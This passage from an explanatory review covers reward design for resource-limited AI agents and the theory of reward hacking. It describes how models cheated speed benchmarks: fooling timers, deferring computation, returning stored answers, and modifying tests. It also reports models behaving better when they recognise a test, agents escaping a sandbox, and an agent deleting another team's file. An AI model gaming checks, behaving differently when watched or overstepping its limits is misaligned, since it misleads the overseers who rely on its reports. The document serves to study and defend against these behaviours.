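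Unlike Kimi Team, Wu and colleagues train the orchestrator and the helpers together, so they have to decide how much credit each helper deserves. If every helper shares the team's result, training reinforces misleading reports when the team succeeds and discourages useful ones when it fails. A judge that can see the correct answer therefore labels each helper's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. If a team has an advantage of +1 because its answer was better than other attempts at the same question, a helper that sent a harmful report gets 0 instead. If the team's advantage is −1, a helper that sent a helpful report also gets 0. Helpers keep the team's advantage if their reports are neutral or if the judge is less than 80% confident in the label.

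The helpers' credit is also divided by the number of helpers that receive any, so starting more helpers doesn't increase their total weight in training. This removes one accidental reward for large teams without adding a penalty for team size.

On BrowseComp, LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than joint training in which every helper shared the team's result, and used 24.5% fewer critical steps. During training, accuracy on the validation questions rose by 6.78 points while critical steps stayed roughly constant. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that more reliable reports save the orchestrator from repeating searches.

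The result shows that poor credit assignment can waste resources, and that fixing it can save some of them without a penalty for resource use. It doesn't show that a penalty is unnecessary, because neither side of the BrowseComp comparison had one. Xie and colleagues' experiment suggests that a single agent does need one. Its tool calls on BrowseComp rose during reinforcement learning when the reward depended only on correctness, and fell when the reward included the efficiency factors. LEAD-RL also isn't entirely "outcome-only", since the judge's labels change what each helper learns. A helper could still escape blame for a failed answer by making a weak report look well supported.

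## Rewarding agents for fast code

In most of the cases so far, the resource charge was a deduction from a reward for something else. When developers want an agent to speed up programs, saving time is the result itself, and a typical reward is

reward = old running time / new running time if the output is right, and 0 if it is wrong

One program times the agent's code and another checks whether its outputs are correct. The agent's code usually runs on the same machine as both programs, so it can interfere with the timing and the correctness check.

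The ratio also has no upper limit. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds and honest work brings it down to 7, which earns a reward of 1.43. A program that does nothing might finish in 0.1 milliseconds, which earns 100 if it passes the correctness test. It earns more on average than the honest program if it passes more than 1.43% of the time. In the invented repair example, faking earned more than honest work only above a certain resource price. With this ratio, the test has to catch nearly every fake from the start.

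### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that converted code written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels and then optimized them. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU), and CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming those chips. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

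Outsiders quickly tested the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code. On 22 February Sakana posted a correction, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, that credits a reader known as main_horse with helping to identify the problem. The evaluation code had a memory flaw, and in a number of cases the system had used it to avoid the correctness check. Without that check, the reward depends on speed alone, so a program that does nothing can earn a high reward.

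The CUDA Engineer combined language models with evolutionary search, which generates many programs, keeps those that score best and produces variations on them. Because it selects programs by their scores, the search can find an exploit without any reinforcement learning.

### Programs that fooled the timer

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to speed up the 250 programs in KernelBench, a standard set of GPU tasks, with the ratio above as the reward. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 resulting programs (32.8%) exploited a flaw in KernelBench's timer. A GPU can run several queues of operations at once, but the timer measured only the main queue. Programs that moved work to other queues therefore appeared faster than they were, and the measured overall speedup was 18×.

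If that 18 is an average over all 250 programs, most of it must have come from the 82 cheats. If the other 168 programs averaged 3.12, as the finished system did, then the cheats averaged about 48 and contributed almost nine-tenths of the total, though they were only a third of the programs.

The model also found ways to:

- put off the computation until the correctness test asked for the values, by which time the clock had stopped
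- shrink the problem, for example by processing less data at once
- return a stored answer from an earlier input, which occasionally passed because the correctness test tolerates small differences

Users on GitHub spotted the postponed computation, which the researchers had missed. In a discussion of *CUDA-L1* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, another reader questioned how the team had measured its speedups. The team replied that it had fixed the timing and added comparisons with stronger baselines. As with the CUDA Engineer, outsiders could find these problems because the developers had published the programs.

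*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives more examples. Some models write a kernel but never use it, and some programs do nothing while the evaluator reads an answer already in memory. Other models call a ready-made library function instead of writing GPU code, which breaks the rules of the exercise but might satisfy someone who only wants a faster program.

### Repairing the clock and the reward

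Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish. They also checked that each program returned finished data, which rules out postponed computation, and compared outputs on 1,000 random inputs instead of the 5 used in earlier work. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 5 random tests 95% of the time, but passes 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Other changes deal with noise, since a program's running time varies between runs. Each candidate runs against the original on its own GPU for 30 minutes, in random order. Li and colleagues split the measurements into seven groups, discard the result if the groups differ too much, and otherwise take the median of the group averages. If the speedup exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous record, they repeat the test on a second GPU and accept the result only if the two differ by less than 10%. The second test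 is a sensible check for noise but offers little protection against cheating, because a program that exploits the timer on one GPU will exploit it on another.

Li and colleagues write that nobody can anticipate these exploits before training. Their system therefore has a second language model check the code for cheating whenever the reward jumps. For comparison, the model is given the three most similar cases from a database of known cheats, which grows whenever somebody finds a new one.

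The paper also limits how much reward a single program can earn. It converts each reward into standard deviations from the mean and caps it at 1.5 either way. This may have less effect than intended, because group-relative training rescales the rewards again afterwards. If seven of eight programs earn the same reward and the eighth earns more, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it seems twice as fast or 18 times as fast, with or without the cap. The cap matters when the other seven differ from one another, since a huge outlier would otherwise shrink the differences between their advantages to almost nothing. The paper justifies the choice of 1.5 by arguing that a 1.5× speedup is already significant, which is odd because the cap is in standard deviations, not multiples of speed.

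Some large speedups are legitimate, so rejecting them all would be a mistake. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros off its diagonal, by another matrix. The original code does the full multiplication, while the trained model's version only scales each row of the second matrix, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast.

Physical limits are a better guide to which results are impossible. Suppose a program has to read 2 gigabytes from memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second. No correct version can finish in less than a millisecond, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds means something is wrong, even if nobody has found the exploit yet. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab now offers a guideline for checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

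After the repairs, CUDA-L1's programs were 3.12 times as fast as the originals on average, but the median was only 1.42 because a few gains, up to 120×, raised the average. The model made 226 of the 250 programs more than 1% faster. Compared with versions that already used CUDA Graphs, a standard way to reduce kernel launch overhead, the median speedup was 1.20. These savings are still useful, but they are much smaller than 18×.

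CUDA-L1 is also vulnerable through its prompts, which show the model two earlier programs with their scores. High-scoring programs are more likely to appear, so an undetected cheat earns reward and can also become an example for the model to imitate.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six of the most capable models of the time. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate reached 94% when the cheat had been accepted, and was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. These agents saw the cheats while working, not during training, but the result is a reason to delete known cheats from the pool of examples instead of just giving them a low score.

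*Dr. Kernel* (2026) builds the check for cheating into the training environment. It also bases part of the reward on profiling, which records where a program spends its time, to discourage what the paper calls lazy optimization. For example, an agent could write a correct kernel for a step that takes 1% of the running time. This isn't cheating, but it can't reduce the running time by more than 1%.

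### Asking models not to cheat

The CUDA-L1 model trained on speed tasks, so it had many chances to find flaws in that timer. General-purpose models find such flaws too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested models on software development and AI research tasks. METR had tried the tasks on people and agents to make the tasks robust to cheating, but recent models still modified the tests or scoring code, or accessed the answer used to check their work. In one example, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast GPU kernel.

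Speed tasks seem especially vulnerable to reward hacking. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* identified one of METR's research-engineering tasks as the easiest to hack. In that task, the agent has to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing the resulting model. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports similar behaviour on GSO, a set of realistic code-optimization problems. The paper found that hard, solvable problems were enough to make models cheat, whereas some earlier tests had used contradictory tasks.

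*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents cheating rates under different prompts alongside METR's findings. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. If each figure came from 20 runs, that would be 16 and 19 cheats, so the increase could easily be chance, but the request clearly didn't help much.

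*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a larger experiment, which gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

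CUDA-L1's prompt tells the model not to reuse earlier results or change the size of the problem, but Li and colleagues concluded that prompting alone couldn't fix the timing exploit. As long as the exploit earns more reward, training pushes the model towards it regardless of the prompt.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals on at least one broad test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security, covers 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, using 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan spread the scenarios over 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared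 file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
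| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top few models means little, but the gap between them and the lowest-ranked models is far too large to be chance.

Cheating was much worse only a few months earlier. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging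 Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

These tests used different tasks, so they can't show how much of the improvement is real. In cybersecurity tasks, the model is supposed to break into systems, so breaking into the scorer may seem less out of place.

### Better goals or better knowledge of the test?

A model may cheat less because it has learned to pursue the task as its developers intended, or because it has learned that graders penalize cheating and so behaves well where it expects to be graded. It would get a low score on Gray Swan's test in either case.

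In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model follows its grader. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then get a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they need to finish. If a model follows the grader, the documents about the grader should affect whether it keeps the promise.

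The documents have to show the two in conflict, because in preliminary tests that described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
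|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. When the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy broke fewer promises than the early one. Anyone who tested them only under that belief would have concluded that training made the model more honest.

The same pattern appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly used the style they believed the grader preferred over the one users or leadership preferred. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main tests. The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. In one, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 before that training.

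As with length penalties, someone reading the models' reasoning could miss this change in behaviour. Earlier research on the same o3 run had found that explicit reasoning about the grader increased during training. But on the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out such reasoning, both the early and the late copy mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

These were unfinished copies of a model from 2025, and safety training may have changed the tendency. Faisal reports that in August Anthropic found that its own models, after learning to cheat in training, later misbehaved more seriously. MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) covered Anthropic's work on correcting such models in October.

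The most direct evidence for the newest models comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt, saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

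So telling the model about the test changed Fable 5.2's behavior, though it had hardly changed Fable 5.1's. Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. This could be a real improvement in its goals, or it may have suspected a test anyway. The line may also have reduced cheating simply by telling the model that the designers cared about how it reached the result. Højmark and colleagues' method would help to distinguish these explanations, because it tests cases where the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a task chosen because the model cheats on it.

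Anthropic's measurements also suggest that awareness of tests affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

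The drop in cheating is therefore probably real on the tests that show it, but at least part of it seems to depend on the model recognizing a test. It also doesn't carry over reliably to speed tasks. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a public task, with known scoring flaws, that asks for a faster version of a graph-matching program. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the timed function and tailored its optimizations to the test data.

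## Fixed budgets in video compression and robot navigation

A designer who can't say how much accuracy a second or a kilobit is worth can often say how many are available. Constrained reinforcement learning uses that number directly. The resource stays out of the reward, and training looks for a policy that will

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total resource use and d is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process.

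### How a limit sets its own price

The usual way to solve the problem turns it back into a sum, the Lagrangian:

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. Since λd is the same for every policy, training a policy on this sum amounts to charging it λ for each unit. The difference is that the training software keeps adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. If the policy uses more than the limit, λ rises. If it uses less, λ falls.

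Suppose the invented repair agent from earlier no longer has the option to fake. Investigating uses 15 units and succeeds 90% of the time, while guessing uses 5 units and succeeds half the time. The limit is an average of 10 units per task, and η is 0.005.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Units used | Compared with the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Investigate | 15 | 5 over | 0.025 |
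| 2 | 0.025 | Investigate | 15 | 5 over | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Guess | 5 | 5 under | 0.025 |

From here λ alternates between 0.025 and 0.05, on either side of the 0.04 threshold. The best policy within the limit investigates half the tasks and guesses at the rest, which repairs 70% of the programs. No fixed λ reliably produces this mixture, because at exactly 0.04 every mixture earns the same reward, and at any other value the agent either always investigates or always guesses. A real policy changes gradually, so small steps in λ can keep it near the mixture.

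The multiplier λ that training finds also measures the value of one more unit of budget per task. Here, that unit would let the agent investigate another tenth of the tasks and repair another 4% of the programs, so λ is 0.04. If the designer loses only 0.02 by supplying that unit, the limit is too tight. *CLAUSE* (2025), which sets separate budgets for graph edges, delay and tokens in a question-answering system, interprets its multipliers this way.

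OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the change with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Normally the designer sets the fine, but with a constraint the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the fine rises until the car meets it. None of the audited driving rewards stated such a rate, which is partly why nobody noticed how many crashes they allowed.

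Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that outsiders can check a stated limit. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes a requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences. If a designer would accept an extra second in return for enough accuracy, a penalty describes that preference better than a limit does.

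### A bit budget for every video

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained an agent to control libvpx, the open-source software for the VP9 video format. They used MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans using a learned model of its environment. For each frame, the agent picks a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the software stores the picture. Lower numbers give a better picture but use more bits. The agent has to maximise picture quality while keeping the clip's bitrate below a target between 256 and 768 kilobits per second (kbps). At 512 kbps, a five-second clip has a budget of 320 kilobytes.

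The right penalty per bit depends on the video. A penalty that keeps a talking-head video at 512 kbps could leave a football match far above it, because fast motion needs more bits. Mandhane and colleagues argue that no single penalty multiplier suits every video and target, and they tested a fixed one. They needed several rounds of tuning to get a stable run, and the resulting agent's bitrate was more than 5% above or below the target in over 99% of encodings.

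Their alternative, self-competition, has no multiplier. For each pair of video and target, the software stores a running average of the agent's past quality and of how far it overshot the target. It then scores each new encoding:

- If either the new encoding or the average is over the target, the agent earns +1 for overshooting by no more than the average, and −1 otherwise.
- If both are within the target, the agent earns +1 for at least matching the average quality, and −1 otherwise.

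Suppose the agent has been overshooting a clip's target by 20 kbps on average. An encoding that overshoots by only 10 kbps earns +1, even if the picture is worse. Once the agent stays within the target, only picture quality counts, and the average it has to match keeps improving.

The table covers 3,062 clips at nine targets each. The first column compares file sizes with those of libvpx's own controller at equal quality.

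| Controller | File size | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero, learned multiplier | +256% | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| MuZero, self-competition | −4.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| The same, plus a small price on bits | −6.3% | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |

The paper's headline saving of 6.28% comes from the last version, which brings back an exchange rate of 0.005 decibels of quality per kbps. Mandhane and colleagues didn't have to guess this rate, because it is roughly the average slope of quality against bitrate in their training videos. Small changes to it made little difference.

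The savings also depend on how you measure quality. The agent trained on PSNR, which reflects the average squared error of the pixels. When quality is measured by VMAF, which is meant to reflect what viewers perceive, the savings shrink to 0.5% without the resource penalty and 1.9% with it. Most of the gain is therefore specific to PSNR, the proxy used in training.

Since each result earns only +1 or −1, nobody has to convert decibels into kilobits. But the reward ignores the size of each win, so an agent could earn a positive total reward by slightly improving six clips out of ten and ruining the other four. The average results suggest this wasn't a serious problem. Self-competition also requires a separate record for each of 100,000 pairs of video and target, and the agent has to encode each pair several times before its average is reliable.

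### A limit on unsafe contacts

In Safety Gym, the limited resource is contact with hazards. Simulated robots have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) sets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. It compares two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that have a learned multiplier, and also tests CPO, which calculates the penalty from scratch at each update. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, as multiples of plain PPO's results.

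| Algorithm | Task reward | Excess over the limit | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, learned multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multipliers nearly eliminated the excess, but the agents lost two-thirds or more of their task reward. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the unconstrained agents earned part of their reward by driving through hazards. This explains less well why Doggo, a four-legged robot, had a task reward under a multiplier of only 0.00 with PPO and 0.05 with TRPO, although unconstrained training taught it to walk and complete tasks. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so a robot that achieves nothing can rank above a capable one that exceeds the limit.

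The third column reflects their argument for applying limits during training. A simulated collision harms nobody, but they expect developers to train more agents in the real world, where failed experiments can cause harm. A fixed penalty might produce a safe policy after thousands of collisions.

Learned multipliers only partly solve this. λ rises after the agent has exceeded the limit, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Rare harms are even harder to control. To match the drunk teenager in the driving audit, the limit would have had to be about one crash per 100,000 crossings. An agent crashing at exactly that rate would crash in only about one of every hundred batches of 1,000 crossings, so λ would drift downwards for most of training and then jump.

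Critics often object that constraints just move the specification problem, because someone still has to define the costs. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it.

### Multipliers that overshoot

The alternating λ in the repair example is a mild case of a general problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ accumulates past excesses. If an agent exceeds its limit by 20, then 10, then 0, λ rises after each of the first two rounds and peaks just as the agent meets the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and eventually the agent exceeds the limit again.

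Their repair, borrowed from control engineering, adds two terms to the multiplier λ, one for the size of the current excess and one for how fast costs are growing. Both respond sooner than the running total. In a Doggo task with a cost limit of 200, costs under the ordinary multiplier swung above and below the limit throughout training, and the extra terms damped these swings.

The extra terms also need tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that λ oscillates if its learning rate or the new terms are too large and responds slowly if they are too small. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls oscillation a serious issue, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce it. The designer no longer has to guess λ but may still have to search for its range. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context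 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ceiling on λ had to be 1 in one environment and 30 in two others, and finding it required testing eight fixed values in each.

### Token budgets against fixed penalties

Unlike Toggle's fixed schedule, a multiplier responds to how much the model writes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average length of a model's answers and give each answer a reward of

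correctness − λ × max(0, (length − B)/B)

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ at 0.2, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it is within the budget and 0.9 if it is 3,000 tokens long. Without the "max", answers within the budget get extra reward for every token saved. When Liu and colleagues tested that version, the model soon collapsed into extremely short, degenerate answers. They also cap λ so that a long correct answer always gets a higher reward than a short wrong one.

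The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics problems for DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model that Peng and colleagues used.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| No length charge (GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| Shrinking cut-off (ThinkPrune) | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| Learned multiplier, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

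The multiplier beat the fixed penalty by three points and used 25% fewer tokens. On a second model, it was one point more accurate and used a third fewer tokens. This is good evidence for the method, although the table includes only one version of the fixed penalty, and a better-tuned one might have come closer. The theoretical guarantee adds little, because it only ensures that the "max" lowers the achievable reward by at most B divided by the maximum length, which is about a half here.

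*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller advantage for learned penalties on resource use. The agents operate simulated apps by writing code, or move around a grid world, with a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The prompt states the total budget and how much is left. The table shows, for each reward, how far the agent's success rate within the budget fell below the best method's on average.

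| Reward | Average shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Learned price for exceeding the budget, plus a penalty for the amount | 2.9 |
| 1 for success within the budget, otherwise 0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed penalty on every unit from the start | 3.8 |
| −1 for any attempt over the budget | 6.0 |
| Learned price for exceeding the budget, alone | 7.5 |
| Attempts cut off at the budget during training | 7.6 |

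The learned weight on resource use did well only when combined with a penalty for the amount. The second rule has no such weight and came almost as close. Each setting used a single random seed, so the gap between the first two rows means little. When every task has its own budget and the agent can see it, a designer might as well try the simple rule first.

The rewards in the second and last rows both give nothing for success over the budget, but the second lets training attempts continue past it. Lamb and colleagues think the agent learns from the extra steps. This is the opposite of Safety Gym's advice, because a robot that exceeds its collision limit may hurt someone, while an attempt that runs over its token budget wastes some computation.

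### Averages, wrong limits and unspent budget

LACONIC's limit applies to the average length of answers in training. In testing, with a different mix of problems, the model averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on AIME 2024, and its overall average of 2,462 was above the budget. *Leash* (2025) also relaxes a strict length limit to an average, because a limit on every answer is hard to guarantee directly. An average limit lets hard problems use more tokens and suits a customer who is billed monthly, but not one who has capped the price of a single job. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead sets a hard limit for each task.

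When budgets differ between tasks, an agent can meet the average budget while exceeding individual ones. Suppose half the tasks allow 10 steps and half allow 30. An agent that uses 18 steps on the first kind and 20 on the second averages 19, which is below the average budget of 20, but it exceeds every 10-step budget by 80%. Lamb and colleagues therefore learn a separate penalty weight for each budget.

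A constrained method enforces its limit even if the limit is badly chosen. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a coding agent to ask questions about unclear instructions, with a limit on the average number per problem. Before training, the agent asked 0.86 questions per problem and its programs passed 69% of the tests. With a limit of 0.75, two runs passed about 75% and 76%. With limits of 0 and 0.25, the agent did worse than before training. With limits above 1, λ stayed near zero and raising the limit brought no further gain. Accuracy still improved in those runs, so ordinary training accounts for part of the benefit. The paper does not compare the method with a fixed penalty.

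*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a fixed length penalty always lowers accuracy somewhat, because the model stops writing once the accuracy gained from another token is worth less than the penalty for it. But any budget tight enough to constrain the model also lowers accuracy. When Liu and colleagues cut LACONIC's budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

A loose limit has the opposite fault. It encourages waste because unspent budget earns nothing. Suppose the repair agent may use 20 units per task, and an investigation that uses all 20 instead of 15 succeeds 90.1% of the time instead of 90%. The agent will choose it, even if each unit is really worth 0.02, so that the extra 5 units are worth 0.10 and gain only 0.001. Mandhane and colleagues treat using the whole bit budget as optimal, which makes sense if the bits have no other use. Their small penalty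 on bits gives the agent a reason to save some. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem and minimises length while keeping performance above a threshold. This removes the incentive to spend the whole budget, but also the incentive to do better than the threshold.

### Getting round the meter

An agent under a limit still has a reason to use the resource in ways that aren't counted. Rajput and Vogelstein count individual questions instead of messages, because an agent with a limit on messages could put five questions in one message. The language model that plays the user does the counting, so the count is only as reliable as that model.

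Lamb and colleagues' agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step. Combining calls isn't cheating, because the prompt had suggested it, and it is useful if the goal is to use fewer steps. But if each call costs money, a limit on steps doesn't control total spending.

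A limit also doesn't fix a weak checker. Suppose the repair agent can fake its work again, which uses 1 unit and passes the checker 80% of the time. Without a limit or a penalty, it would investigate every task. With a limit of 10 units, it earns the most reward by investigating 64% of tasks and faking the other 36%. The limit does less damage here than a fixed penalty of 0.02 per unit, which would make the agent fake every task. But if the designer tightens the limit to 5 units, the share of fakes rises to 71%.

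## General results on when a written objective can be trusted

Most of the repairs so far have left the agent some way to score well without doing the task. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that almost no proxy reward can rule this out. Their standard is so strict, however, that a reward function can fail it without causing harm.

### When two reward functions disagree

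Two reward functions are hackable, in their sense, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from policy π to policy π′ then raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true objective:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. A tie under either one doesn't count as a disagreement.

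Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| Value to the owner | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

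If the robot can only clean a room or not clean it, a rough rule is that a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter no more than any single detail that stays in. The rule fails if the robot can also act at random. In the first row, for example, cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half the days, earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Switching from the kitchen to the attic raises the proxy and lowers the true value, so the pair is now hackable.

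The same happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits. You can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward function as a direction. The further a point lies in that direction, the higher the policy's expected return.

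If two reward functions point in different directions, an agent that can adjust all its action probabilities freely can make a small change to its policy that earns more under one and less under the other. This is impossible only if one of the reward functions is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. Two reward functions are equivalent, for example, when a designer makes one from the other by doubling every reward or adding a shaping reward of the kind the 1999 theorem allows.

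The theorem still holds even if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small moves in every direction.

A finite list of policies is different because there are gaps between the policies' visit counts. A designer can turn the proxy's direction slightly, until it ties two policies that the true objective ranks differently, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues proved that finite lists always allow such a proxy if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so a proxy cannot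 tie two policies that behave differently without tying them all.

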